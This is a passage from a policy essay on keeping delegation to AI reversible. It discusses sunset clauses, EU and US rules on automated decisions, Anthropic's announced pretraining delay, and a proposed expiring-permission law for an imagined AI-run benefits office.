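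The deadline also gives people something to bargain with. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Sunset Review* (2019) complains that few agencies now disappear, and that interest groups attach provisions to sunset bills that could never pass alone. In the 2017 session, legislators enacted 17 sunset bills after reviews of 24 bodies, according to the Texas Comptroller. They failed to renew the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session. The lieutenant governor had used the deadline to press for an unrelated bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use.

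About 36 American states adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* describes how a senator who had served twice on the Texas sunset commission tried to abolish it.

Even a clause that legislators almost always renew can be valuable. Since 1689, British monarchs have needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime. Parliament has nearly always given it, and still renews the law on the armed forces at least every five years, but no government can keep an army without asking. In contrast, Parliament passed a "temporary" law against terrorism within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. It was meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years.

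So the renewal rate matters less than whether legislators could realistically have refused. In the surveillance case, Snowden had given them new information, and the country could evidently manage without the powers for a while. In the benefits office after the fifth step, by contrast, AI would be checking AI, so legislators would learn little between votes, and stopping the system would leave people without money.

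### Limits on AI that already exist

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The imagined legislature could still let AI decide every claim, as long as the law included those safeguards.

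The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by having a person sign whatever the program recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's credit, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation at the benefits office's second step could count as a decision once caseworkers almost always follow it. Britain, which kept the regulation when it left the EU, loosened its version in 2025. It now allows most automated decisions if people can contest them and have a human review them.

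The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are permitted but count as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If officials enforced these duties strictly, the benefits office would have to keep some people who can judge a claim, though AI could still decide most claims.

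These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament voted in June to postpone them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for systems like this one moved by 16 months while the duties stayed the same. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the whole law to take effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and objects that the EU has mostly just gained time. Someone who wants strict limits has a different reason to worry, because legislators postponed this one just before it would have restricted anyone.

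The United States has no general law of this kind. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a 2024 White House memo that required federal agencies to offer human consideration and remedies when AI affected people's rights. The next administration replaced the memo about a year later, though it kept some requirements, such as human oversight of high-impact uses. A new president can easily change a limit like this because it isn't in a statute. State laws are more durable. Since 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, to make any decision to deny insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary.

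A US defence law passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement, made after a meeting, was not a treaty and included no way to check whether either side was complying. It also covers only the decision itself, so a human would still formally decide even if AI chose which warnings reached a president and how to describe them.

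Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. These laws don't restrict delegation much, since a program can reject a claim without having legal rights. They do stop people from giving AI rights that would be hard to take back, such as the right to own property. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI from serving as a company's director or manager.

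### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also limit themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

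The delay may be expensive for Anthropic but make little difference to the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

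Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. According to Lifland, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

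*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets similar results, finding that the shorter wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

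These estimates measure only lost time. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could be worth more than a three-day delay suggests, if Anthropic uses the time well. But the delay is a weak precommitment, because Anthropic can end it on any day and decides for itself whether it has met its own standard. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training and release of dangerous models. Such a law would bind Anthropic more firmly, and it would bind its competitors too. Seip would have expected the proposal to bind competitors, but this also means that Anthropic wouldn't fall behind by being careful.

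### A rule for the benefits office

The imagined legislature could combine both tools in a short law, passed before AI decides every claim:

1. Any permission for AI to decide claims, hear appeals or propose eligibility rules expires after three years. The legislature can renew it by a majority vote on that question alone.
2. Caseworkers decide a random quarter of all claims before seeing the AI's answer. Human referees hear a random share of appeals, and anyone who loses an appeal before AI can have a human hearing.
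3. Before each renewal, an independent auditor publishes a list of everything AI does in the office and compares the office with how it worked before the first step. The legislature then votes on whether it would set up such an office today.
4. If a permission lapses, the office has 12 months to give the work back to people. Claimants whose decisions are late receive provisional payments.
5. Changing this law takes two majority votes with a general election between them.

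The permissions should expire in different years, so that refusing to renew one never shuts down the whole office. The provisional payments also make refusal easier, since legislators will renew almost anything if people otherwise can't pay their rent.

The third part is meant to stop legislators from comparing each step only with the last. Texas already does something similar. Its sunset reviews now cover whether an agency uses AI, how the agency oversees it and what difference the AI makes. But an agency that took one step a year could take 12 between reviews. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost adds that shutting a system down must not require abilities that the people in charge don't have. The auditor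 should therefore be able to reach a verdict without relying on the office's own AI.

The size of the human share in the second part depends on how fast the office needs to recover. Suppose each trained caseworker can train one new colleague in six months, so that their number doubles in that time. If people decide a share f of the claims now, the months they need before they can decide all of them are

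6 × log₂(1/f)

With a quarter of the claims, this takes 12 months, the time the fourth part allows, and with 5 percent it takes about 26 months. Real training may be faster or slower, but an office that knows how long its own training takes can work out the share of claims it needs.

At the imagined error rates of 5 percent for caseworkers and 3 percent for AI, this protection causes five extra mistakes a day, or 1,250 in a working year, because people decide 250 of the 1,000 daily claims. The office could catch many of these mistakes by having a second caseworker review every claim on which the first and the AI disagree.

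The fifth part entrenches the law by delaying changes to it, without requiring a supermajority. Sweden amends its constitution in much the same way. This is close to the safeguard Waldron recommends against panic, because a majority that still wants the change after an election can make it.

### Rivals, evasion and an office that can't go back

The benefits office has no rivals, since its claimants can't go elsewhere and a cheaper office in a neighbouring country doesn't threaten it. Armies and AI companies do have rivals. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The same pressure weakens treaties. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.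 A limit on AI in such fields needs to bind competitors jointly and give them some way to check on each other.

Evasion is a bigger danger for the office. A manager could call the AI's decisions "recommendations" and have staff sign them, so that no permission ever expires. The law should therefore define a human decision by what the person does. The auditor could plant errors among the recommendations and, if staff miss most of them, treat the AI as the decision-maker. Requiring staff to reject a minimum share of recommendations would be easier to cheat, because they could reject a few at random.

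No law can make a minister read the eligibility rules before approving them, but legislators could require the minister to explain any change in public and answer questions without the AI's help. That would at least make it embarrassing not to have read the rules.

The rule is most likely to fail because the office can no longer let a delegation lapse. A finance minister might cut the share of work done by humans to 2 percent in a difficult year and promise to restore it later. A yearly drill would reveal the lost ability, and the law could forbid new delegations until the office passed. But if the legislature ignored the result, no later expiry date would be credible, because everyone would know the legislature had to renew.

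A legislature that adopts the rule late has the same problem from the start. It would have to rebuild the human share before setting the first expiry date. At the assumed rate of training, raising it from 2 percent to 25 percent would take about 22 months. If the office had no trained caseworkers left, it would have to find retired ones willing to come back and teach.
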